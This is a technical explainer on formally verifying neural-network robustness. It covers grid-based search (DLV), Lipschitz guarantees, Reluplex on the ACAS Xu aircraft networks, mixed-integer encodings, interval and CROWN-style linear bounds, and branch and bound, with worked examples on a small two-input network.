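The search starts at the input and applies a manipulation, then applies another from each new point until the next step would leave the region. Huang and colleagues call this sequence of points a ladder. A set of ladders is complete if it branches into every valid manipulation at every point, forming a full tree. It is covering if the boxes along the ladders together fill the region. The network is safe with respect to the manipulations if the label stays the same along every ladder in a complete and covering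 set.

A computer can check this second kind of safety because the ladders contain only finitely many points. Two theorems connect it to the first kind. By Theorem 1, a network that is safe on the whole region is also safe with respect to any set of manipulations, because the ladders contain only points in the region. Any label change on a ladder is therefore a real error.

The converse, Theorem 2, holds only if the manipulations are minimal. A manipulation is minimal if it cannot be split into two smaller ones that meet at a point whose label differs from the labels at both ends. The label may still change from one end to the other, but the search will detect that. If both ends of a minimal step have the correct label, the box between them contains no error. Since the boxes cover the region, the region is safe if the search finds no label change.

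Huang and colleagues call their layer-by-layer analysis sound, and complete if the manipulations are minimal. They use these terms for a search for errors, where sound means that every reported error is real and complete means that the search misses none. In a proof of safety the two terms trade meanings, so soundness is the property that requires minimal manipulations.

For images, minimality holds automatically when each step changes a pixel by one grey level, because pixel values are whole numbers and no image lies between two neighbouring grid points. Searching only real images also avoids adversarial examples that stop working once their pixel values are converted to whole numbers. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) tested 20 programs that generate adversarial images and found that 14 succeeded less often after this conversion. In some cases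 the success rate dropped from 100% to 10%.

A search in unit steps would have to cover too many images, as with the 3^784 versions of the handwritten 7, and Huang and colleagues describe it as impractical. DLV takes much larger steps, usually in a hidden layer, where the values are not whole numbers.

### Nine points on the small network

The small network from the first section shows how much depends on minimality. Its robustness radius at (0, 0) is 0.375. Take the region of radius 0.36 and a step of 0.36, which gives a grid of nine points with these margins:

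| | x1 = −0.36 | x1 = 0 | x1 = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 = 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| x2 = 0 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| x2 = −0.36 | 1.00 | 1.36 | 1.72 |

All nine margins are positive, so the search reports that the region is safe. The report is correct, because 0.36 is less than 0.375. But the nine margins alone don't justify it. Suppose someone adds three ReLUs to the network and uses them to raise the rival class's score by

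s = 200·[max(0, x1 − 0.17) − 2·max(0, x1 − 0.18) + max(0, x1 − 0.19)]

This is a narrow spike that reaches 2 at x1 = 0.18 and is zero except where x1 lies between 0.17 and 0.19. None of the nine grid points has an x1 in that range, so the new network has the same margins as the old one at all nine. At (0.18, 0), though, its margin is 1.18 − 2 = −0.82, which is an error well inside the region.

The steps are minimal for the first network but not for the second. To tell which case applies, one has to know whether any point between the grid points has the wrong label, which is very nearly what has to be proved.

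### From one layer to the next

Huang and colleagues accept that nobody can normally confirm that the steps are minimal, so they instead make the steps finer as the search moves deeper into the network. They expect deeper layers to help because a network gradually rearranges images until a simple boundary can separate the classes. Liu and colleagues describe the same idea in terms of sampling and note that counterexamples are easier to find close to the output.

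Starting at a layer that the user picks, the algorithm does the following:

1. It chooses a region in the current layer. If this is not the first layer it has searched, the region must be large enough that mapping it back by one layer covers the previous region.
2. It chooses manipulations that refine the previous ones, which means that a sequence of new steps can reproduce every old step.
3. It checks the ladders for a change of label. If it finds none, it reports that the network is safe at this layer and moves on to the next. If it finds one, it maps the point back to an image and stops.

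If the search finds no error, it ends at the output layer. By Theorem 3, safety with respect to the refined steps implies safety with respect to the old ones, so each layer applies a stricter version of the previous layer's test. Passing these tests proves safety only if the steps become minimal at some point.

DLV chooses regions and steps using Z3, an SMT solver, which decides whether some choice of values satisfies a formula that includes arithmetic. To choose a region, DLV uses Z3 to check whether a candidate covers the previous region, and enlarges the candidate until it does. To choose the steps, it uses Z3 to check whether, for every point in the previous region and every old step, a chain of at most h new steps reproduces that old step. It adjusts h and the step sizes until this condition holds.

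Z3 also maps activations back to images. A ReLU has no inverse because it turns every negative number into zero, so Z3 works backward one layer at a time, searching for any earlier values that satisfy the layer's equations. Sometimes no such values exist, which means no image produces the activation, and DLV discards it. If Z3 finds an image, DLV runs the network on it to get the label.

Z3 thus never has to solve for all the layers at once. Reluplex, a solver-based verifier from 2017, encodes the full network, and its developers demonstrated it on networks with 300 ReLUs. DLV can be run on networks with millions of weights because the problems it gives the solver are much smaller.

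### An error between the grid points

Huang and colleagues demonstrate the refinement on a network that labels points in the plane as above or below a curve. The network has two inputs, three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs each, and two outputs. After training on 5,000 points, it is more than 99% accurate.

They examine the input (3.59, 1.11) and let each coordinate move by up to 1, so the region is a square with the first coordinate between 2.59 and 4.59 and the second between 0.11 and 2.11. With a step of 1, the grid has nine points: the input, the four corners and the midpoints of the sides. The curve passes through the square, so part of the region has the other label. But all nine points happen to lie on the same side of the curve, so DLV reports that the network is safe with respect to these manipulations.

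In the first hidden layer, DLV selects two of the 20 neurons, numbers 17 and 19. It lets their values change by up to 3.6 and 3.52, which is enough to cover the original square, and works out finer steps. When Huang and colleagues map the new grid back to the plane, it forms a denser, slanted pattern of points. One point lies on the other side of the curve, so DLV now reports the network as unsafe.

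The first verdict was wrong about the region, and the refinement corrected it. But the method doesn't guarantee that a refined grid will hit the error. The second grid and the grids in the remaining layers could all have missed a narrower strip of the other label crossing the square.

### Making the search affordable

The first layer of the MNIST network that Huang and colleagues tested produces 21,632 values. Even if the search changes only 150 of them and each can take two values, there are 2^150 combinations, a number with 46 digits. DLV uses two shortcuts to make the search feasible.

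DLV first selects which values may change and keeps the rest fixed. In the starting layer, it picks the values furthest from the layer's average, on the theory that they represent the most explicit information about the image and that changing them is most likely to change the label. In each later layer, it considers only neurons that depend on a value already selected, and picks the one furthest from the average.

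The second is to divide the selected values into small groups, which Huang and colleagues call features, and to assume that the features are independent. The search can then go through the combinations within each feature separately. If the features contain d1, d2, …, dm values, this replaces one problem of size

2^(d1 + d2 + … + dm)

with m problems of sizes 2^d1, 2^d2, …, 2^dm. In all the image experiments a feature had five values. For 150 values, that makes 30 features with 32 combinations each, or 960 combinations in total.

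DLV explores one feature while holding the others at their current values, then moves to one point in that feature and continues with the next feature from there. A single-path search takes the features in a fixed order, while a multi-path search tries many orders using Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs that tries random continuations and spends more time on the promising ones.

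This search can miss an error. In the small network at radius 0.4, with x1 and x2 treated as separate features, the label is safe up to a distance of 0.6 if only one input changes, but if both change, an adversarial example lies beyond 0.375. Exploring x1 alone therefore finds no error. If the search then moves to (0.4, 0) and explores x2, it reaches (0.4, 0.4) and finds the error. If it moves to (−0.4, 0) instead, the lowest margin it can reach is 0.2, and it finds no error. The features are not independent, because x1 and x2 feed the same ReLU, so the result depends on which point the search happens to choose.

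### What DLV found

Huang and colleagues tested DLV on a 12-layer MNIST network with 600,810 weights and an accuracy above 99%. They started in the first hidden layer and let each selected value go up or down by 1. With a limit of 150 selected values, DLV found a label change for most images after altering fewer than 100 values, and for some after altering fewer than 30. Finding an adversarial example took up to several minutes. With a limit of 40, some images passed the check at every layer through to the output.

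Huang and colleagues also used 500 random test images to compare DLV with the signed-gradient attack and the Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA), an attack that changes only the pixels it identifies as most influential. DLV used a single path for this comparison.

| Method | Setting | Images broken | Average L2 distance | Average L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gradient | ε = 0.1 | 17.5% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
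| Signed gradient | ε = 0.2 | 70.9% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Signed gradient | ε = 0.4 | 97.2% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| DLV | 75 values | 52.3% | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| DLV | 150 values | 79% | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| DLV | 450 values | 98% | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| JSMA | change of 0.1 | 92% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| JSMA | change of 0.4 | 99% | 0.11 | 0.02 |

L1 distance normally means the sum of the changes to all pixels. The figures here must be averages per pixel, since a sum of 0.25 would be less than the signed-gradient attack's change to a single pixel. They also cover only the images for which each method found an adversarial example, so the fairest comparison is between the settings that succeeded on nearly all images. Among those, JSMA's adversarial examples were closest to the original images, followed by DLV's and then the signed-gradient attack's.

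The multi-path search can find a misclassification closer to the original image than JSMA does. On one image of a 7, JSMA reached a misclassification at an L2 distance of 0.17. DLV searched many paths in the input layer, changing pixels by the same amount as JSMA, and found one at 0.14. DLV may take longer because it follows so many paths.

Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), a group that included three of DLV's four authors, later reported less favourable results in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*. They compared several attack programs on 1,000 MNIST images and 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. On MNIST, DLV changed 13.0 pixels on average and took about three minutes per image, while the Carlini–Wagner attack changed 7.1 pixels and took 17 seconds. On CIFAR-10, both changed 3.5 pixels, but DLV was ten times slower. DLV stops at an error without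 checking whether a nearer one exists, so these results are consistent with the claim that it finds errors that exist, but they mean that its upper bounds on the distance to the nearest error were often loose.

In their original CIFAR-10 experiments, Huang and colleagues used a network with 1,250,858 weights. For one photograph of a car, DLV found no error when it could change between 25 and 125 values, but at a limit of 145 it found an altered version that the network classified as a truck. For other photographs they allowed 500 changed values, and finding an adversarial example took between a few seconds and 20 minutes. The alterations to these pictures were visible, but the original label was still correct.

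The traffic signs came from a German collection with 43 classes. The network recognised one stop sign with a confidence of 1.0, but after the multi-path search altered the image, it classified the sign as a 30 speed limit with a confidence of 0.79. This search took about 20 minutes. Making the network misclassify an 80 speed limit as a 30 took seconds and a much smaller alteration, and its confidence in the wrong answer was 0.99.

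The largest network was VGG16, a competition benchmark with 138 million weights. DLV started in its second layer, which has 3,211,264 values, and could change up to 20,000 of them. The network classified one photograph of a street sign as a "bird house" after 6,346 changes, about 0.2% of the layer. DLV found no misclassification for a second street sign photograph with all 20,000 changes, but that search held more than 99% of the layer's values fixed.

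### How much of the guarantee is left?

According to the paper's abstract, the method finds adversarial examples, if they exist, "for the given region and family of manipulations". This is true of the pure algorithm in a narrow sense. A full tree of ladders covers every grid point, so the search finds any error that lies on one. To rule out errors between grid points, the steps must also be minimal. As used on images, DLV has neither a full tree nor minimal steps.

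The selection of values is probably the largest gap. A search that changes only 150 of 21,632 values can't find an adversarial example that changes any of the others. Almost any change to a picture will change some of the others, because each pixel usually feeds many neurons in the first layer. Most points in the searched region also don't correspond to any picture, since 784 pixels can't set 21,632 values independently. Huang and colleagues ran most of their image experiments from a hidden layer and specified no region of images, so a pass in those experiments doesn't give even an approximate lower bound on the robustness radius.

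The refinement is only approximate as well. When Huang and colleagues required the new steps to reproduce the old ones exactly, the steps became so small that the search took unacceptably long. They therefore allowed the new steps to differ from the old ones by up to a set tolerance. The tolerance was 0.1 for the network with two inputs, but 1.0 for all the image networks, the same as the step in the starting layer. Theorem 3 is about exact refinement and doesn't cover this approximate version.

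The framework also assumes that features are independent. Huang and colleagues support this assumption with a general argument about the structure of natural images, but don't test it on the networks they search. A multi-path search relies on it less because it tries features in different orders, but it would have to try every order and every point to avoid the assumption entirely. This is presumably why they describe verification as "exponential in the number of features" and the computation for larger images as prohibitive. If features were independent, the computation would grow only in proportion to their number.

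Any of these shortcuts can make DLV miss an error, but none can produce a false alarm, because DLV runs the network on the altered image before it reports an error. As used on images, DLV is therefore an attack. It found adversarial examples for 98% of the digits but did not certify the remaining 2% as robust.

Surveys interpret the guarantee differently. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) calls the method sound and complete and concludes that if it finds no adversarial example, none exists for the region and manipulations considered. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) warns that too coarse a grid can miss violations. Liu and colleagues state that DLV is sound only if its search tree is minimal.

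When Liu and colleagues wrote their own version of DLV, they couldn't ensure that the tree was minimal, so they changed how the program proves a property. It first computes limits on the outputs that the whole region can produce, and it declares the property proved only if those limits rule out an error. This makes the program sound, but it now uses the layer-by-layer search only to look for counterexamples, not to prove the property.

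### A limit on how fast the scores can change

The spike in the modified small network works only because it is extremely steep. If the network's output can't change steeply, a grid point classified with a large enough margin guarantees that the points around it get the same class. Two follow-up papers, *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) and one by Wu and colleagues a year later, use this to replace minimality with a condition that can be calculated. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) states that a Lipschitz constant can guarantee "the minimality of the manipulations".

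Write K for a score's Lipschitz constant, so that moving the input by t changes the score by at most K·t, and suppose a grid has spacing τ. Under L∞ distance, no point in the region is more than τ/2 from a grid point. Wu and colleagues require, at every grid point x′,

τ ≤ 2·g(x′) / (K1 + K2)

where g(x′) is the margin at x′, K1 is the constant for the winning class and K2 is the largest constant among the other classes. If the condition holds, the margin can't fall below zero before the next grid point takes over. If the grid points also all have the correct label, the region is safe.

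On the small network, the score h2 has a constant of 2 and 4·h1 has a constant of 8. The smallest margin on the region of radius 0.36 is 0.12, so τ can be at most 0.24/10 = 0.024. This gives a grid of 31 points along each side, or 961 in total. Checking them all proves that the region is safe, which checking the nine points could not do. In the first section, the same constants, used from the centre alone, proved safety only up to a radius of 0.1. The spike would raise the second constant to about 208, and the grid would have to be so fine that some of its points landed on the spike.

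Wicker and colleagues' original condition was not really usable, because it relies on the smallest difference in confidence between any two inputs with different labels. For a continuous network this difference is zero, since two inputs just either side of a boundary get almost the same confidence, so the condition requires a step of size zero. Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating the difference from the training and test images, which gives a positive number but makes the guarantee depend on images that nobody has checked. Wu and colleagues' version avoids this problem by using the margin at each grid point instead.

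The second part of their theorem is harder to apply. It states that the nearest misclassified grid point gives the true radius to within half the diagonal of a grid cell, which is 14 times the grid spacing under L2 distance on a 784-pixel image. But the condition must hold at every grid point, including the misclassified ones. If the label changes inside the region, two neighbouring grid points have different labels, and both need a large margin despite being one step apart. Under L∞ distance this is possible only if the scores change at their maximum rate between the two points, and under L2 distance on an image it is impossible. The condition can therefore help prove that a region contains no error, but it can't be used as stated to locate the nearest error in a region that has one.

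### Searching the grid as a game

A valid grid is still far too large to search point by point. With 31 points per side, the grid for a 784-pixel image has 31^784 points, a number with 1,170 digits. Wu and colleagues prove that the computation their method needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. They roughly estimate that there are 1000^20 positions to search for small images and 50000^100 for the larger photographs of ImageNet.

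Both papers therefore organise the search as a game between two players. The first player chooses a feature, here a part of the picture, and the second changes one or more values inside it by one step. Both players try to reach an adversarial example as close to the original as possible in order to estimate the robustness radius. Wicker and colleagues find the features with SIFT, an older image-processing method that picks out distinctive spots in a picture without using the network. The search then needs only the network's outputs, not its weights.

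Monte Carlo tree search plays the game and keeps the closest adversarial example found so far, whose distance gives an upper bound on the radius. Wicker and colleagues used it to attack the winning network from a traffic-light recognition challenge, where each picture has 37,632 values. Changing an average of 4.85 values changed the label, and the search took 0.3 seconds per picture. They then tried to make the network label 500 pictures without a green light as green, and succeeded with all of them. In one picture, changing a single pixel changed the label from red to green, with 90% confidence.

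Wu and colleagues added a different search, A\*, to compute the lower bound. It always continues from the point with the smallest estimated total distance to an error. The estimate adds the distance already covered to the least further distance at which the label could change, which is the margin divided by K1 + K2. Because this estimate is never too high, the search can't skip a nearer misclassified grid point. Once it has explored everything up to some distance without finding an error, no misclassified grid point lies within that distance. The lower bound depends on a correct Lipschitz constant, which the method takes as given, and on a step small enough for that constant.

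The two bounds approach each other slowly as the searches continue. For one MNIST image of a 4, Wu and colleagues report a lower bound of 0.012 and an upper bound of 2.84 in L2 distance after a few rounds. The lower bound corresponds to changing a single pixel by three grey levels, and the upper bound to turning about eight pixels from black to white. Each further round for the lower bound took minutes at first and could take hours once the tree had grown. When Wu and colleagues allowed changes to more of the image but kept computation fixed, the gap between the bounds widened.

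They also let the players compete. The first player then picks the features that are hardest to exploit, and the outcome shows whether some part of the picture is safe to alter even though others are not. For a photograph of a ship divided into ten features, at least one feature could be altered in any way up to an L2 distance of 0.48 without changing the network's classification. Within a distance of 1.75, altering any one of the ten could change it.

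Other work kept the grid and looked for settings with less to search. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) counts changed pixels instead of measuring how much they change, and certifies that changing up to a certain number of pixels cannot change the label. The grid then covers only a few pixels at a time, but a digit image contains 80 million sets of three pixels. *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (2019) builds the grid from optical flow, the apparent motion between the frames of a video.

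The approach is still used for systems with few inputs. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey of methods for systems that change over time, explains that a grid is worth the computation because its guarantee does not depend on a confidence level, whereas random samples combined with a Lipschitz constant give a guarantee only with a certain confidence. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) also divides a system's possible states into cells and uses Lipschitz constants to extend results from the centre of a cell to the rest. For some checks, however, it directly computes bounds on the network's output over the whole cell, because these are usually tighter than those from a Lipschitz constant.

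## How can stability be proved for every point in a region?

A grid leaves gaps between its points, and covering them with a Lipschitz constant usually requires too many points to check. Other verifiers use the network's formulas, which hold at every point in a region. Most start from a constraint system like the one Bastani and colleagues described in 2016. Its linear equations are easy to handle, and the verifiers differ mainly in how they treat the two cases each ReLU adds, where its output is either zero or equal to its input. Bastani and colleagues kept only one case for each ReLU, but a proof has to cover both.

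### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear constraints. The simplex method keeps a current value, a lower limit and an upper limit for every variable. The equations always hold, but some values may lie outside their limits. Each step moves one such value back within its limits and adjusts other variables so that the equations still hold. This may push another variable outside its limits, which a later step corrects. The search ends with a solution when every value lies within its limits. It ends with a proof that no solution exists when a value lies outside its limits and no other variable can be adjusted to bring it back.

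Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, its input z and its output h, and temporarily allows h to differ from max(0, z). Once every variable is within its limits, the program picks a ReLU where h is still wrong and changes z or h so that h = max(0, z). If it has repaired the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into one case with the ReLU on and another with it off. Splitting every ReLU at the start would also be correct, but n ReLUs would produce up to 2^n problems.

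Suppose we want to know whether the small network has a point within 0.4 of (0, 0) where the margin is zero or less. In this region z2 is never below 0.2, so the second ReLU is always on and the equation h2 = z2 can replace it. One possible run for the other ReLU goes like this:

1. At (0, 0), h1 is 0 and the margin is 1, which is too high. Raising h1 to 0.25 brings the margin to 0.
2. Now h1 disagrees with its input, z1 = −0.5. The repair sets z1 to 0.25, which requires x1 + x2 = 0.75, for example x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0.35.
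3. This changes h2 to 1.05, so h1 must be 0.2625 to keep the margin at 0, and the two values disagree again.
4. Further repairs set z1 to 0.2625, 0.2594 and 0.2602. They approach 0.26 but never reach it, so Reluplex eventually splits.
5. In the case with the ReLU on, h1 = z1 is just another equation, and the simplex method finds the solution (0.4, 0.36), where the two classes tie.

At radius 0.35, neither case has a solution, which proves that the network is robust there.

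The program also recomputes the limits as it runs. If the new limits show that a ReLU's input can't change sign, the ReLU needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that they needed to split only about 10% of the ReLUs. When two limits contradict each other, Reluplex identifies the split that caused the contradiction and returns directly to it, skipping any later, unrelated splits.

### The aircraft networks

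Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The property about distant aircraft that Albarghouthi describes comes from these networks. The system originally took its advice from a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified flight hardware. Its developers therefore trained 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. It has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers, and its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs score the possible advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

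For each property, Reluplex searched for an input that violates it.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time for the settled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
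| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | all proved | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advice, the network repeats it or reports "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |

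Reluplex proved three more properties, each for a single network, in 5.5 to 50 hours. The 41 proofs of the property in the top row took 1.5 million splits in total, far fewer than the 2^300 on-off combinations of a single network.

The 35 violations in the second row were acceptable on reflection, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The violation in the last row was a real discrepancy between the network and the table. Simulations had also shown it, and the plan was to retrain the network.

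Reluplex can also check robustness around a single input. For one input to an ACAS Xu network, the proof took 6 seconds at radius 0.01 and 4 hours at radius 0.1. For another input, Reluplex found an adversarial example at radius 0.05 and proved that there was none at 0.025, so the robustness radius is between 0.025 and 0.05.

General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. On eight easy problems about two of the networks, Reluplex solved all eight, in at most 93 seconds each. Four SMT solvers solved at most two each within four hours, and two of them, including the Z3 solver that Huang and colleagues used, solved none. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three. According to its logs, it was quick when it could avoid splitting into cases and otherwise timed out.

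Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018) explain in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* that the networks' developers chose many small networks over one large one because of hardware constraints. This also happened to make each network easier to verify.

Unlike a grid search, which checks only sampled points, Reluplex covers every point in the region. However, it uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their precautions against rounding errors do not guarantee soundness.

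### One binary variable for each undecided ReLU

Gurobi's poor showing suggested that general optimisers were the wrong tool, but Tjeng and colleagues showed that much depends on how the problem is written down. They used mixed-integer programming, which means linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between l and u everywhere in the region. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is always on, and if u is at most 0, it is always off, so in both cases an equation describes it exactly. Otherwise the neuron is unstable, and it gets a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

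h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u·a

h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

When a = 0, the constraints force h to be 0, and when a = 1, they force h to equal z. These constraints describe the ReLU exactly, so a solver that searches all values of a gives a complete answer.

In the region of radius 0.35 around (0, 0), z1 lies between −1.2 and 0.2 and z2 between 0.3 and 1.7. Only h1 needs a binary variable, so the solver checks two cases instead of four. The reduction is much larger in real networks. One of the digit classifiers that Tjeng and colleagues verified has 4,804 ReLUs, but on average only 121 of them could be unstable at ε = 0.1. Their limits on the outputs also ruled out an average of 6.6 of the 9 wrong labels before the search began.

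The solver doesn't try every combination of the binary variables. It first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program, and it fixes a variable to 0 or 1 only if the answer is inconclusive. How much this first step achieves depends on l and u. For the small network, it turns the constraints on h1 into

h1 ≤ (z1 + 1.2)/7

and the lowest possible margin is −0.1. Several earlier encodings used one number for both limits, the larger of −l and u. That would let z1 range from −1.2 to 1.2, the constraint would weaken to h1 ≤ (z1 + 1.2)/2, and the lowest possible margin would be −1.8. The true minimum is 0.2.

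Tjeng and colleagues measured this effect on the same digit classifier. Verifying an image took 3.5 seconds on average with separate lower and upper limits, and the solver settled at least half of the images without branching. With a single number for both limits, the average rose to more than an hour. Their verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the nearest adversarial example for small digit networks.

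### Interval bounds

The limits l and u have to come from somewhere. The cheapest source is interval arithmetic, which follows the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron from layer to layer. For the small network at ε = 0.35, the calculation is short:

- z1 lies in [−1.2, 0.2], so h1 lies in [0, 0.2].
- z2 lies in [0.3, 1.7], and so does h2.
- The margin h2 − 4·h1 is at least 0.3 − 4·0.2 = −0.5.

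The true margin can't be lower than −0.5, but because this bound is negative, it proves neither stability nor instability. The calculation combines the smallest h2, which occurs at (−0.35, 0.35), with the largest h1, which occurs at (0.35, 0.35), and no single input produces both. Intervals give the range of each neuron's values but leave out the neurons' dependence on the same inputs, and in a deep network the resulting error grows with every layer.

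Intervals are exact for the inputs to the first layer of ReLUs because the pixels can vary independently. For later layers, Tjeng and colleagues compute intervals first and run a slower linear program only for neurons whose sign the intervals do not determine. They stop the calculation for a neuron as soon as its sign is known, since tighter limits would not improve the description of that ReLU.

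### Linear bounds

To keep track of the shared inputs, a verifier can bound each neuron by a linear formula instead of a pair of numbers. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, developed the best-known version of this, called CROWN. It encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of its input range, and the lower line passes through the origin with some slope α between 0 and 1:

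α·z ≤ h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

CROWN then works backwards from the margin. It replaces each ReLU output in the margin's formula with one of the two lines. To get a lower bound, it uses the lower line if the output's coefficient is positive and the upper line if it is negative. It then expresses the ReLU's input in terms of the previous layer and repeats the step until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a linear formula that never exceeds the true margin in the region, and its minimum over a box can be calculated in one line of arithmetic.

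In the small network, h2 is always on and can stay as it is. The coefficient of h1 is −4, so the upper line replaces it, which is again h1 ≤ (z1 + 1.2)/7. The margin is then at least

z2 − (4/7)·(z1 + 1.2) = 0.6 + (3/7)·x1 − (11/7)·x2

The coefficients' absolute values add up to 2, so the lower bound over the region is 0.6 − 2·0.35 = −0.1. This is much closer to the true minimum of 0.2 than the −0.5 from intervals, but still inconclusive.

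In a deeper network, drawing the lines requires limits on the inputs to each ReLU, which come from running the same backward calculation from every layer. With m layers of n neurons, the amount of computation grows as m²·n³, and no solver is needed. The lines change with the region, so CROWN repeats the calculation for different values of ε to find the largest radius it can certify. In a test by Zhang and colleagues on a digit classifier with four layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN certified an average L∞ radius of 0.00997, which was 21% larger than that of an earlier method whose two lines had to be parallel. It took under four seconds per image on one processor core. Similar lines can enclose smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, which have no direct equivalent of the ReLU's on-off encoding.

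The slope α of the lower line can be chosen. CROWN sets it to 1 if u ≥ −l and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. But the smallest area doesn't always give the best bound. For example, if z lies between −1 and 1.1, CROWN uses slope 1, which gives a lower bound of −1 on the ReLU's output. Slope 0 is better for bounding the output itself, because it gives the true minimum of 0.

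An improved version called α-CROWN treats the slopes as adjustable parameters. In the sequence LeCates and Wu (2026) describe in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, intervals first identify the unstable neurons, CROWN then supplies the initial slopes, and gradient steps adjust them, with a new backward calculation after each step. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the result is sound whenever the optimisation stops. α-CROWN can't improve the bound of −0.1 for the small network, because that bound uses only the upper line of h1, which is fixed.

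On trained networks, linear bounds can certify a radius much smaller than the true one. Tjeng and colleagues compared several linear-bound methods that predate CROWN with exact distances on small digit classifiers. Under L∞ distance, the best certified radius was less than half the true radius, and the gap was wider for deeper networks.

### Branch and bound

When a bound is inconclusive, a verifier can divide the problem into parts and bound each one separately. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) shows that several earlier verifiers are special cases of this scheme, called branch and bound. Applied to the margin, it works as follows:

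1. Compute a lower bound on the margin for the whole region. If it is positive, the region is safe.
2. Otherwise, run the network on some points in the region. If the margin is negative at any of them, that point is a counterexample.
3. If neither step settles the question, split the region into parts and treat each part in the same way. Discard a part once its lower bound is positive.
4. If no parts remain, the region is safe.

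For the small network, the natural split is on the sign of z1. If z1 is negative or zero, h1 is 0 and the margin is 1 + x1 − x2, which is at least 0.3. If z1 is positive, the margin is 3 − 3·x1 − 5·x2, which is at least 3 − 8·0.35 = 0.2. Both bounds are positive, so the network is robust at radius 0.35.

A verifier can also split the input region. If it cuts the square into quarters through (0, 0), h1 is off in three of them, where the margin is at least 0.3, 0.65 and 1. In the remaining quarter, where x1 and x2 are both positive, z1 lies between −0.5 and 0.2 instead of −1.2 and 0.2. The upper line is steeper but tighter over this narrower range, which raises the linear bound to 0.2.

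Splitting the inputs suits networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, which has five. An image has too many, since halving the range of each of 784 pixels would make 2^784 parts. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019) therefore split on the ReLUs. They report that this handled convolutional networks with many inputs on which earlier methods often failed.

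The order of the splits can make a large difference. One common rule is to estimate how much each split would raise the lower bound and pick the ReLU with the highest estimate. A more careful rule is to take the best few candidates, compute the bounds after splitting each one, and then choose among them.

For years, most verifiers of this type used a linear-programming solver to bound each part, because it is easy to add a condition such as z1 ≥ 0 to a linear program. CROWN is much faster, especially on graphics processors, which can bound many parts at once. *Fast and Complete* (2020) used gradient-tightened linear bounds in this way inside branch and bound and was up to five times faster than the best verifiers of the time. But ordinary bound propagation can't fully use the conditions that the splits add. Although it can treat the split ReLU as on or off, it still takes the minimum over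 the whole box, including points that belong to another part.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to include the conditions. For an example in the small network, take the part of the region where z1 ≥ 0 and look for the lowest value of z2. The minimum over the whole box is 0.3, at (−0.35, 0.35), but z1 is −0.5 there, so this point lies outside the part. Now subtract β·z1 from z2, where β is any number that is not negative. Since z1 isn't negative in this part, the subtraction can only lower the value, and a lower bound on z2 − β·z1 is therefore also a lower bound on z2. With β = 1,

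z2 − z1 = 1.5 − 2·x2 ≥ 0.8

and 0.8 is the exact minimum of z2 in this part. The bound is valid for every β ≥ 0, so gradient steps can search for the best value, just as they do for the slopes α.

β also helps when splits contradict each other, so that no input satisfies them all. Ordinary bound propagation may not detect this, and the verifier may keep splitting an empty part. A large enough β can raise the lower bound in that part above zero, which lets the verifier discard it. Wang and colleagues report that their verifier was up to 1,000 times faster than branch and bound with a linear-programming solver. If the verifier runs out of time, the smallest lower bound among the remaining parts is still a valid lower bound on the margin, and often a better one than a single relaxation would give.

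### Why relaxation errs on the safe side

Intervals and linear bounds are both relaxations, so they cover every input in the region but also allow some neuron values that the network can't produce. The minimum over this larger set can't be higher than the true minimum, so if the relaxed minimum is positive, the true one is too.

The linear bound of −0.1 is a false alarm. It comes from the input (−0.35, 0.35), where the relaxation allows h1 to be 0.1 and the margin to be 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. Running the network once on that input gives h1 = 0 and a margin of 0.3.

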